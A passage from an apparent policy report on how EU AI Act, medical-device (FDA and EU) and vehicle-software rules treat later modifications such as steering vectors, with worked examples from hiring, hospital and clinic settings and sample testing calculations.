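Only the provider's assessment determines whether a change was planned, so a deployer that buys a high-risk system and adds its own vector can't turn that into a planned change by writing a plan afterwards.

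### The older rules behind the definition

The idea of a substantial modification comes from EU product law. As CERRE explains, the Commission's 2022 Blue Guide to that law treats a modified product as new if three conditions are met: its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard is of a different kind or the risk is higher; and somebody supplies the modified product or puts it into service. Fitting a much more powerful motor to a lawnmower would probably meet this test, but replacing a broken motor with an identical one would not.

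The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, has a definition much closer to the AI Act's:

| | Blue Guide | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Products under EU product law, including software | High-risk AI systems | Software and connected devices |
| Necessary effect | A different hazard or a higher risk | An effect on compliance, or a new intended purpose | An effect on compliance with security requirements, or a new intended purpose |
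| Legal force | Guidance | Law | Law |

The AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" omits the Blue Guide's condition that the hazard must change or the risk must increase. A regulator could reasonably read that condition into the definition, because the recital refers to the "commonly established notion" in product law. This reading would keep harmless improvements from counting as substantial modifications.

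The Blue Guide also reduces the work of reassessment, because the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. An engineer can usually tell which aspects those are for a lawnmower. This is much harder for a steered model, because steering can have side effects on unrelated behaviour. The provider would have to repeat many of the tests to find out which aspects had changed.

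Guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act shows how the Commission could make the AI Act's definition of substantial modification more precise. The draft guidance listed questions for deciding whether a software update is a substantial modification, including whether it allows new kinds of attack and whether it makes a known risk more likely or more serious. It also gave examples of updates that do and do not qualify. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the final version of 27 July 2026 covers substantial modification and contains 67 practical examples across all its topics. The guidance is not binding, and the main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027.

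These questions would suit steering well. An engineer who asked only about the purpose of Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector would treat it as routine, but asking about attacks would give them a reason to test it. Before the final version came out, CERRE thought the AI Act could borrow the method but not the thresholds, because the Act covers much more than security.

### A hiring tool with adjustable weights

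CERRE illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical retailer that buys a tool for screening job applications. The vendor's assessment covered ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later also uses the tool to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the vendor's assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are probably substantial, because they add a new purpose, new data and new functions.

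Four smaller changes are harder to judge:

| Change | Who makes it | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Using the tool for all the retailer's jobs | Retailer | It affects more people, but the task is still ranking applicants |
| Retraining on the last twelve months of applications | Retailer | The data are of the same kind, but results may shift between demographic groups |
| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer, through the vendor's own interface | The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may not |
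| Replacing the general-purpose model inside the tool | Vendor | The product keeps its purpose, but its accuracy changes significantly |

The scoring weights are the closest parallel to steering, because a steering vector's strength is also a number that a deployer can set. Suppose the tool scores applicants from 0 to 10 for experience and for availability at weekends, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Anna scores 8 and 4, and Ben scores 5 and 8. Anna's total is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4, and Ben's is 6.2. If the HR department swaps the weights, Anna's total falls to 5.6 and Ben's rises to 6.8. Parents of young children may find it difficult to work weekends, so the new weights could disadvantage them as a group even though the code is unchanged.

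It makes sense to treat a new setting of the weights as foreseen only if it lies within the range that the vendor assessed. The vendor built the interface, so it must have expected customers to change the weights, but it may have checked the tool for bias only at the default setting. If providing a control were enough to make every setting foreseen, vendors could avoid reassessment by adding controls for everything. CERRE reads the exemption for learning systems in a similar way, since their changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

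The vendor decides how wide that range is, which CERRE calls a strategic choice for providers. A broad first assessment costs the vendor more but lets its customers adjust the tool freely. With a narrow one, a retailer that moves the weights too far could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. Before buying the tool, a customer would be wise to ask which settings the vendor assessed.

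### An update that disturbs other systems

A change to one system can also cause problems in another that nobody modified. CERRE's second example is a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, each assessed separately. System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward and triggers alarms earlier for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's results to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

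The vendor of System A recalibrates it on newer data from more patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned this update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the other vendors tested their systems with System A's old estimates.

Suppose System C uses sensitive alarm limits for patients whose risk is above 10%, and an update to A lowers an 80-year-old patient's estimated risk from 12% to 8%. The new figure may well be more accurate, but she now gets the looser limits, which C's vendor tested on a group without patients like her. If she deteriorates, the alarm may come later than before, and D may plan her discharge too soon.

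If the rules are read as applying to each system separately, nobody in this example has to reassess anything. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on classification suggest a possible solution. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, they treat linked systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. If the same approach applied to modifications, the update to A would be a change to the whole chain, and somebody would have to check its effect on C. The hospital would be the natural choice to do this because it connected the systems, but it may know very little about how each one works.

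Runtime modifications can depend on one another in the same way. The clinic chain made its steering vector for one version of a model. If it later installs the developer's newer version and keeps the vector, the vector may have a different effect even though the configuration file hasn't changed.

### Lists of changes, and small changes that add up

CERRE wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that normally do and don't count as substantial. The proposal follows EU guidance on software in medical devices, which combines examples of both kinds with a flowchart. CERRE also proposes sorting changes by whether they occur in the model (such as fine-tuning), the surrounding system (new system prompts), the safeguards (reconfigured output filters) or the organisation's procedures. CERRE doesn't mention steering, which would fit best in the first group because it alters the model's calculation.

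Such lists would help small companies that can't afford a lawyer for every update. But a list that described changes by their purpose would often be wrong about steering. For example, "changes to the format of the output" sounds like an obvious entry for the list of harmless changes, and it would cover the JSON vector. CERRE's proposed criteria are more useful because they concern effects: new functions that add risk, and significant changes in performance, bias or robustness. CERRE also suggests numerical thresholds where feasible.

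A company could still make many small changes, none of them substantial, and end up with a very different system. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether such changes together amount to a substantial modification. It says the check would let regulators be lenient about individual updates, but warns that it would add to companies' compliance work.

The check would work only if it compared the current system with the one the provider assessed. Suppose a system includes the right warning in 95% of urgent cases, each update lowers that rate by one percentage point, and a regulator treats a loss of three points as substantial. The third update reaches that limit, but a company that compares each version only with the previous one will never find a substantial change. The company therefore has to keep the assessed version in working order, or at least keep its test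 questions and results. This is fairly easy with steering vectors and separate adapters, since the company can restore any earlier version from its saved settings.

### Systems without an assessed baseline

Everything so far assumes that somebody assessed the original system for a particular purpose. Nobody does this for a general-purpose chat system, because it has no single purpose and is not normally high-risk. Its developer may have published hundreds of test results for the underlying model, but these don't show that the system is accurate enough for ranking applicants or advising patients. CERRE points out that the framework for substantial modifications relies on a comparison that cannot be made for such a system.

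Article 25(1)(c) fills part of the gap because it depends on a new purpose instead of a technical change. It works when a company deliberately builds a recruiting tool, but much less well when the purpose changes gradually. In another of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its staff a general assistant. HR employees rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates. It is unclear when the company has given the system a high-risk purpose. If the first comparison is enough, a great many employers will become providers. CERRE raises a similar question about AI agents that take on high-risk tasks without anybody deciding to use them for that.

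The draft classification guidelines might return some of this responsibility to the companies that sell general-purpose systems. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the newsletter datalawgy, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable must consistently exclude high-risk uses, or those uses will count as intended under the guidelines. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote them.

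Once a company has assessed a high-risk system, that version becomes the baseline, including any steering vector that was active at the time. Switching that vector off would therefore be a change to the assessed system, and possibly a substantial one, even though it would restore the developer's original model.

### Whether the clinic's drafting tool is high-risk

The clinic chain downloaded a model and built its own drafting tool around it. If the tool is high-risk, the chain is its provider from the day the tool goes into service. This doesn't depend on Article 25, because building a system and using it under one's own name is enough under the Act. If the tool isn't high-risk, the steering vector can't be the kind of substantial modification that requires reassessment.

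The tool could be high-risk in two ways. One is through Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses in eight areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Healthcare isn't one of these areas, but the entry on essential services includes systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare. A tool that drafts replies to routine messages probably falls outside this entry, even if an urgent message occasionally arrives. The Act can also exempt a listed system that only does preparatory work. The chain might argue that drafting qualifies, although an authority could disagree.

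The other way a system can be high-risk is through EU product law. This applies if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an assessment by an outside body. EU law generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Software that only improves the wording of a doctor's answer probably isn't a medical device, but software that reads a patient's symptoms and drafts advice on how soon to see a doctor looks much more like one.

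The July 2026 amendment's provisions on safety components favour both sides. Under the new Article 6(1a), as published on EUR-Lex, a system used solely for the non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience is not a safety component. Recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that the provider's intended purpose determines whether a system has a safety function. But under Article 6(1b), a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, as a missing warning could. These provisions matter only if the drafting tool is part of a regulated product, such as a certified patient-monitoring system. The chain's tool apparently stands alone, so its status depends on whether it is itself a medical device.

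The chain can't avoid the question by having staff approve each draft. Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. On the facts given, the tool could be classified either way, and the chain's own description of what the drafts are for would matter a lot.

### Whether steering would affect accuracy or robustness

Suppose the drafting tool is high-risk and the chain assessed it before adding the vector. The assessment included 200 messages describing urgent symptoms, and 190 of the drafts (95%) contained the right warning. With the vector, 170 do (85%). If the assessment set a minimum of 90%, the steered tool fails and the modification is clearly substantial. If the minimum was 80%, the tool still passes, and the chain could argue that a fall of ten points doesn't "affect" compliance. That argument would be weak in a service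 for patients, because missed warnings have tripled from 10 to 30.

If the assessment never measured warnings, the chain has nothing to compare the new results with. It would have to test the unsteered tool as well, which it can do because it still has the original weights.

Robustness is harder to test. Recital 37 of the amending regulation includes unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack among the risks the requirements address. Researchers have found some steered models vulnerable to attack, but this matters less here because patients are unlikely to attack a clinic's drafting tool. But they do write unclear and rambling messages, and nobody seems to have tested how steering a model against hedging affects its replies to such messages.

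The vector could also weaken human oversight, since a nurse may be less likely to recheck a confident draft than a hedged one. This risk is plausible but unmeasured. The chain should still consider it, because human oversight is one of the requirements a substantial modification can affect.

Finding a good strength for a vector takes many trials, and the chain might be tempted to run them on real patients by sending a tenth of its messages through a steered version to see how staff respond. CERRE finds it unclear whether tests like this, on a system already in use, count as research or as deploying a modified system. The Act exempts research and development before release, but this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Providers of high-risk systems can run such tests under a separate legal route, but they need a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the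 people involved. Running the trials on old messages would avoid most of these difficulties.

### When the duties start

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Both dates are later than originally planned.

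Older systems get a longer exemption. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, a high-risk system that is lawfully on the market or in service before the new requirements start to apply to it doesn't have to meet them as long as its design remains unchanged. A significant change to the design after that date makes all of them apply, including a first conformity assessment. If the clinic's tool is a medical device, the steering vector and adapter already in use would be part of the old design. A new vector in September 2028 could end the exemption if a few thousand numbers in a configuration file count as part of a system's "design", a term the recital doesn't explain.

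In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission promised to publish guidelines in 2026 on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain. By early December, it appeared to have published neither, even in draft. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the draft guidelines on classification also came late, in May instead of February.

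Most technical standards for high-risk systems are also still in development. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records only one published standard, on quality management. A company that wants to know whether a steering vector affects its system's accuracy or robustness therefore has to choose its own measures and limits, which a regulator may later disagree with.

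## Changes approved in advance for medical devices

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can write a predetermined change control plan that sets out which changes it may make later, how it will test them and what result counts as a pass. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reviews the plan together with the device. Such a plan could probably cover a steering vector with a few fixed strengths in a device that does one well-defined task. It wouldn't cover a vector that a clinic adds to a device it has bought, because the plan applies only to the manufacturer's changes.

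### The ordinary rule and the exception

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US system evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely unchanged. Most AI devices have reached the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that a moderate-risk device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

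After a device receives 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer needs a new clearance before it makes a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For devices with premarket approval, the manufacturer needs further approval before any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. The 510(k) rule is broad because it covers changes that "could" have a significant effect. A manufacturer that wanted to apply a steering vector to software that advises patients would therefore have to consider how the vector might affect the software's warnings, even if no test had yet shown a problem.

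Requiring a new submission for a change is awkward for software that its manufacturer retrains every few months. The FDA proposed change control plans for AI in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. Since then, a change has needed no new submission if it is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. It is guidance, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

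The draft of this guidance covered only machine learning, but the final version covers all AI. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) considered this the most noteworthy difference between the two. The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's page for the reissued version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations* (2025), describes the same three parts of a plan.

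### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These changes should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness and must keep it within its intended use. Typical examples are retraining on more data from the same kind of patient, or accepting images from more types of camera. The manufacturer also has to explain whether software or a person makes the change, and whether every device gets the same version or some sites get their own.

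The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change, including data collection, retraining, performance tests and release. The manufacturer keeps the test data separate from the data used for training and tuning, and sets the pass marks in advance. It compares the modified device with both the latest version and the original, so a gradual decline over several updates would show up.

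The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This last step is necessary for steering because, as Hewitt found, two vectors together can have an effect that neither has alone.

### What the FDA authorises

The FDA authorises the plan as part of the device and lists the plan's title and version number in its authorisation letter. It must first find that the device would meet the legal standard with each planned change. If the manufacturer can't fix a problem with the plan, the FDA may still authorise the device without the plan.

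The FDA doesn't review the results of each later change. The manufacturer produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it in its own records. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the manufacturer's quality system, its internal procedures for controlling design, production and changes. For a high-risk device, the FDA must refuse the plan if the manufacturing methods or controls don't meet the agency's quality rules.

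A change that isn't in the plan is subject to the ordinary rule. If the change is in the plan but the manufacturer didn't follow the protocol, the change will probably need a new submission. If the modified device fails its tests, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't make the change. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

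Deviating from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", legal terms for a product that nobody may sell across state lines, and the FDA can seek its seizure or a court order. Rewriting the plan to fit the change normally requires a separate submission.

### An alarm that goes off too often

One hypothetical example in the FDA guidance is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity (the share of real emergencies the software detects) must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

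The guidance leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is three percentage points, so the manufacturer has to show that the retrained software detects at least 87% of emergencies. It tests the software on 1,600 emergencies and finds a sensitivity of 89%. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 1,600) ≈ 0.015

The true sensitivity is therefore probably at least 87.5%, and the software passes if false alarms have also fallen enough. With only 400 emergencies, the margin of error would double to about three points. The software would then fail with the same 89%, because its true sensitivity could be 86%.

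If the retrained software passes its tests, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and documents the change, without making a new submission. But if the software also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise this, because the plan included neither the claim nor a way to test it. In another example, a manufacturer of software for ventilator settings needs a new submission because, although it planned the change, it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

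At least one company has described a real update of this kind, to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity, which is the share of people without the disease whom a test correctly clears. The protocol also required the company to check that the update was no worse for subgroups of patients, and to avoid using the same patient's data in both the training and test sets.

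### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, studied 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what kept manufacturers from using the plans. For 72% of the plans, public documents reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

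*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined the public summaries more closely. It identified 34 FDA-cleared radiology AI devices with a plan as of April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The summaries scored from 0 to 8, with an average of 5, on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance. None described continuous performance monitoring or specified how far performance must fall to trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, since manufacturers can keep trade secrets out of public documents, but a hospital that relies on the summary can't tell whether they do.

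The FDA has continued to favour these plans in 2026. On 1 April, it refused to exempt four kinds of radiology software from 510(k) review, and suggested that manufacturers use change control plans to achieve some of the same aims. Carey describes the FDA's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. For one type of software, the FDA had put on hold every application that it eventually cleared over several years, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of these manufacturers already had authorisation for a similar product. If experienced manufacturers often get their tests wrong, a clinic testing its own steering vector probably will too.

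In June, an FDA order placed a type of imaging software with a change control plan in the moderate-risk class, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools*. Later products of the same type can now use the simpler 510(k) route. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on these plans for medical devices in general as a priority. Other countries may follow. In August, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which regulators can use to write their own rules, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

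### A plan for a steering vector

Suppose a company sells clinics a tool that drafts replies to patients, and the FDA regulates it as a device. The company wants to be able to reduce the hedging later by steering the model. The FDA's guidance doesn't mention steering, but it covers manual changes to an AI model, and a plan could look like this:

| Element | What the plan would state |
|---|---|
| Base model | One set of weights, identified by a checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) |
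| Permitted direction | One stored vector, with its own checksum, applied to named layers, and no other vector at the same time |
| Range of α | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, and nothing in between |
| Test set | 1,000 messages with urgent symptoms and 1,000 routine ones, from clinics that supplied no letters for making the vector |
| Pass mark for safety | The right warning in at least 945 of the urgent drafts, and no significant rise in needless warnings in the routine ones |
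| Pass mark for benefit | Staff correct significantly fewer drafts |
| Rollback | Set α to 0 if a monthly check of 200 urgent messages finds 17 or more missing warnings |

Without the routine messages, a tool could pass by putting a warning in every draft. The benefit also needs a test, because changes in a plan are supposed to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and satisfying a preference for a brisker style does not count as either.

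The pass mark of 945 follows from the same calculation as in the alarm example. Suppose the unsteered tool includes the right warning in 95% of urgent drafts and the plan allows a loss of two points. The company then has to show that the true rate with steering is above 93%. For 945 correct drafts, the lower limit is:

0.945 − 1.96 × √(0.945 × 0.055 / 1,000) ≈ 0.931

With 944, the limit falls just below 93%. The clinic chain's steered model, which gave the right warning in 85% of drafts in the earlier example, would fail by a wide margin, and no patient would receive its replies. A test with only 200 urgent messages would be too small for this plan, because a tool that still scored 95% would have a lower limit of 92% and would fail without having got any worse.

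Testing several strengths also makes the tool more likely to pass by chance. If the true rate were exactly 93%, a single test would wrongly pass the tool about 2.5% of the time. If a company tried five strengths and kept whichever passed, that chance could be up to 12%. The company should therefore choose the strength on separate tuning data and use the test set once. If it tries several strengths on the test set, it needs a stricter pass mark.

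The company might also want to recalculate the vector every year from newer letters. Each new vector needs the full set of tests, even if the company proposes a limit on how far its direction can differ from the old one's. Suppose the limit is a similarity of at least 0.95, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. A vector that meets it could still have a component of √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31, almost a third of its length, in a direction that the old vector didn't affect. If the warnings depend on that direction, the new vector could remove them.

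Rollback is the easiest part, and the monthly check should work reasonably well. If 5% of warnings were still missing, the check would rarely find 17 or more misses in 200 messages, but if the share had risen to 15%, it almost certainly would. But switching off the vector doesn't help patients who have already received a reply. One question in the FDA's guidance is whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data after an update and report meaningful differences. The company could rerun the affected messages without steering and ask the clinics to contact anyone whose reply had lost a warning, but only if it had logged which replies were steered.

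### Whether tests can limit the side effects

Side effects are easier to control in a device than in a general chatbot. The drafting tool has one task and one kind of user, its weights are fixed, and there are only five strengths to test. The FDA also expects manufacturers to check performance that a change isn't meant to affect but might. For the drafting tool, this could include checking whether drafts give the correct dose of a medicine, keep to the facts in the patient's record and use the right language.

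Rare errors are harder to rule out. Suppose the company checks 1,000 steered drafts for wrong doses and finds none. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of drafts, or 0.3%. If clinics use the tool for 200,000 replies a year, up to 600 could contain a wrong dose. To show that no more than 20 would, the company would need somebody qualified to check 30,000 drafts and find no wrong doses.

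The tests don't limit effects that nobody measures. For example, an engineer writing a plan for Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector might not think to test refusals. The FDA has a similar concern about devices based on generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that the agency thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. The FDA is therefore considering benchmarks, and has drawn ideas from how the medical profession examines and supervises physicians.

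These ideas come from a discussion paper that the FDA (2026) announced on 18 August. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper isn't guidance and counts 26 questions in it. The agency had received more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device by June 2026. A plan for a steered language model would therefore have had no precedent then.

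Advance approval seems reasonable for a single vector at strengths the manufacturer has already tested, as long as the manufacturer also monitors the drafts. Approving a category such as "changes of tone" would be much riskier, because vectors with similar purposes can have very different side effects. But a plan limited to one vector gives the manufacturer little extra freedom, because the manufacturer could instead test the five strengths before the original submission and ask the FDA to authorise them all at once. The plan would add only the option of retesting later, for example after recalculating the vector.

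### The plan belongs to the manufacturer

The FDA's guidance assumes that one company makes the device, tests it, writes the plan and carries it out. A device that uses a language model may involve at least three organisations: the developer of the base model, the manufacturer of the device and the clinic that uses it.

The manufacturer may know little about the base model, and the model's developer can change it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists updates to the underlying model as one way generative devices may change over time. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a change control plan doesn't let the manufacturer replace the model however it likes. Even if it did, a steering vector made for the old model would need new tests.

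The discussion paper raises the possibility of a "foundation model device master file". A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that device manufacturers can refer to in their own submissions. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and each device company would still have to show that its product is safe and effective. The proposal could help manufacturers that use closed models. The developer of a free open-weight model has less reason to prepare a file, but the manufacturer can at least keep the weights fixed.

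A plan can let clinics have different versions of a device. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the software for particular sites, which the guidance calls a local adaptation. The company selling the drafting tool could offer each clinic the strengths that have passed its tests. A clinic that chose 0.3 would be using the device as authorised. If the clinic loaded its own vector, the plan wouldn't cover the change, because the manufacturer hadn't specified or tested it.

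### When somebody else alters a device

US rules define a "remanufacturer" as anyone who does something to a finished device that significantly changes its performance or safety specifications, or its intended use. Like the original manufacturer, a remanufacturer normally has to register with the FDA, run a quality system and report serious injuries, and it may need its own marketing submission. Servicing doesn't count as remanufacturing because it returns a device to its original specifications, and a clinic generally doesn't become a remanufacturer by installing the manufacturer's own update.

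A vector that cut correct warnings from 95% to 85% would surely change performance significantly. A much weaker vector might not, but the clinic would have to test it to find out. The clinic might not know the manufacturer's specifications either, since the public summary of a device often leaves out the details.

Licensed practitioners are exempt from registration if they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. The obvious example is a doctor who adjusts a device for her own patients. It is less clear whether a company that runs many clinics could rely on the exemption.

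In the EU, Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation (2017) places the manufacturer's obligations on anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market or in service, or who modifies such a device so that its compliance "may be affected". The threshold for modifications looks lower than the American one, because a realistic possibility of non-compliance could be enough. Article 16 exempts adapting a device for an individual patient within its intended purpose, but this wouldn't cover a vector that affects the replies every patient receives.

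The EU regulation has no close counterpart to the American plan. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, manufacturers deal with changes mainly through their quality systems and notified bodies, the private organisations that assess devices. The AI Act's exemption for changes planned in advance is the nearest equivalent, but it doesn't specify how detailed the description of those changes must be.

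Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation has a separate rule for devices that hospitals and other health institutions make for themselves. A recital mentions modifying devices as well as making them, so the rule can probably cover an altered device too. The institution doesn't need a notified body, but the device must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements. The main conditions are:

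- The institution doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It justifies in writing why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance.
- It publishes a declaration about the device, keeps documentation on its design and performance, and reviews experience from clinical use.

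### What this means for the clinic

These rules apply only if the clinic chain's drafting tool is a medical device. US law excludes software for a health facility's administrative support from the definition of a device, so a tool that only drafted replies about appointments wouldn't be one. It also excludes some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

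If the tool advises patients on how soon to see a doctor, it probably counts as a device in the United States as well as in the EU, unless its drafts also show the nurse the basis for that advice. The chain could argue that a nurse reads every draft before it goes out, but if a draft only tells the patient to wait, rereading the patient's message won't show the nurse why the tool gave that advice. Steering against hedging could make this worse, because it could remove the reason along with the qualification in a sentence such as "this is probably a virus, since you have no fever".

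If the tool is a device, the chain's position depends on where it came from:

| What the chain does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a device and chooses a strength that the manufacturer has assessed | Ordinary use | Ordinary use |
| Buys a device and adds its own vector | Remanufacturer, if performance or safety specifications change significantly | Takes on the manufacturer's obligations if compliance may be affected, unless the in-house rule applies |
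| Builds its own tool on an open-weight model | Manufacturer, though practitioners may be exempt from registration | Manufacturer, with lighter duties if the in-house rule applies |

The clinic chain is in the last row. It made its own device rather than altering someone else's, because the general-purpose model it downloaded isn't a finished medical device. In principle, the chain could therefore submit its own change control plan to the FDA. It would first need a marketing authorisation for the tool, which would be a large undertaking for a company whose business is treating patients.

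It is unclear how far US device law should apply to tools that health providers make for their own use. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate system for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use, so that these models neither count as commercial devices nor go unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that three experts support the plan. The plan would apparently not cover an ordinary chain of clinics.

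In the EU, the chain could try to use the in-house rule, but two of its conditions could be difficult to meet. If each clinic is a separate company, sharing the tool among them could count as a transfer to another legal entity. The chain would also have to show that its patients have specific needs that no device on the market can meet. This would be hard to show because the staff's dislike of hedged drafts is not really a patient need, and it would be even harder if a manufacturer started selling a certified drafting tool with adjustable hedging.

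## How software updates to vehicles are approved

Carmakers can change the software in cars they have already sold, much as a deployer can change a model already in use. In Europe and elsewhere, UN Regulation No. 156 requires an authority to audit how the manufacturer handles updates. The manufacturer also needs approval for any update that affects what the authority originally approved. The United States lets manufacturers decide for themselves whether to release an update and intervenes later if a vehicle turns out to be unsafe.

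Both systems assume that one company controls the software. They therefore suit a developer that updates its own model better than a deployer that changes somebody else's.

### Approving a design before sale

To obtain type approval, a manufacturer gives the authority documents and sample vehicles. A test laboratory, called a technical service, checks whether they meet the rules. Once the authority has approved the type, the manufacturer can build any number of cars to the same design without having each one tested. A car usually needs several approvals, such as one for its brakes and another for its steering.

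Software makes this harder because a manufacturer can change every car of a type at once, years after the tests. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree common vehicle rules. Its *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which came into force in January 2021, addresses this problem. The regulation's definition of a software update includes a change to configuration parameters, so the rules still apply when a manufacturer changes only the numbers a program uses. In an AI model, the strength of a steering vector is a number of this kind.

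The manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system (its procedures for preparing, checking, delivering and recording updates) before it can get a vehicle type approved under the regulation. The certificate lasts up to three years. SecureWorld describes a check every three years as typical. The authority can also inspect the procedures between those checks, and it can withdraw the certificate if the procedures no longer meet the requirements.

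The audit covers the manufacturer's procedures, not each update later made under them. The US device regulator similarly relies on manufacturers' quality systems when it authorises a change plan.

### The number that identifies approved software

Regulation 156 connects software to approvals through the RXSWIN, or RX software identification number. The X stands for the number of the UN regulation under which the authority approved the system. UL Solutions, a testing company, gives the example of steering, which comes under Regulation 79. Its number would start with "RX79" and continue with the manufacturer's own code for a version of the steering software.

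For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer keeps a register of the relevant software versions, with data such as checksums to confirm that nobody has altered the files. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and ask the manufacturer what it stands for. If the car doesn't store these numbers, the manufacturer must instead declare the software versions to the authority, and an inspector must be able to read those versions through the port. In both cases, the manufacturer must protect the information in the car against unauthorised changes.

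The RXSWIN must change when new software leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars can therefore have the same RXSWIN but slightly different software, as long as the difference doesn't affect the approval. UL Solutions recommends a unique number for each software version, which would make the number more useful for tracing faults.

### One update from start to finish

Suppose a carmaker wants its lane-keeping system to follow sharper bends. The documents for the steering approval state that the system produces a sideways acceleration of at most 2.5 metres per second squared, and the update would raise this to 2.8. For a car travelling at speed v around a bend of radius r, the sideways acceleration is:

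a = v²/r

At 100 kilometres per hour, the old software can follow bends with a radius as small as 309 metres, and the new software can follow bends as small as 276 metres.

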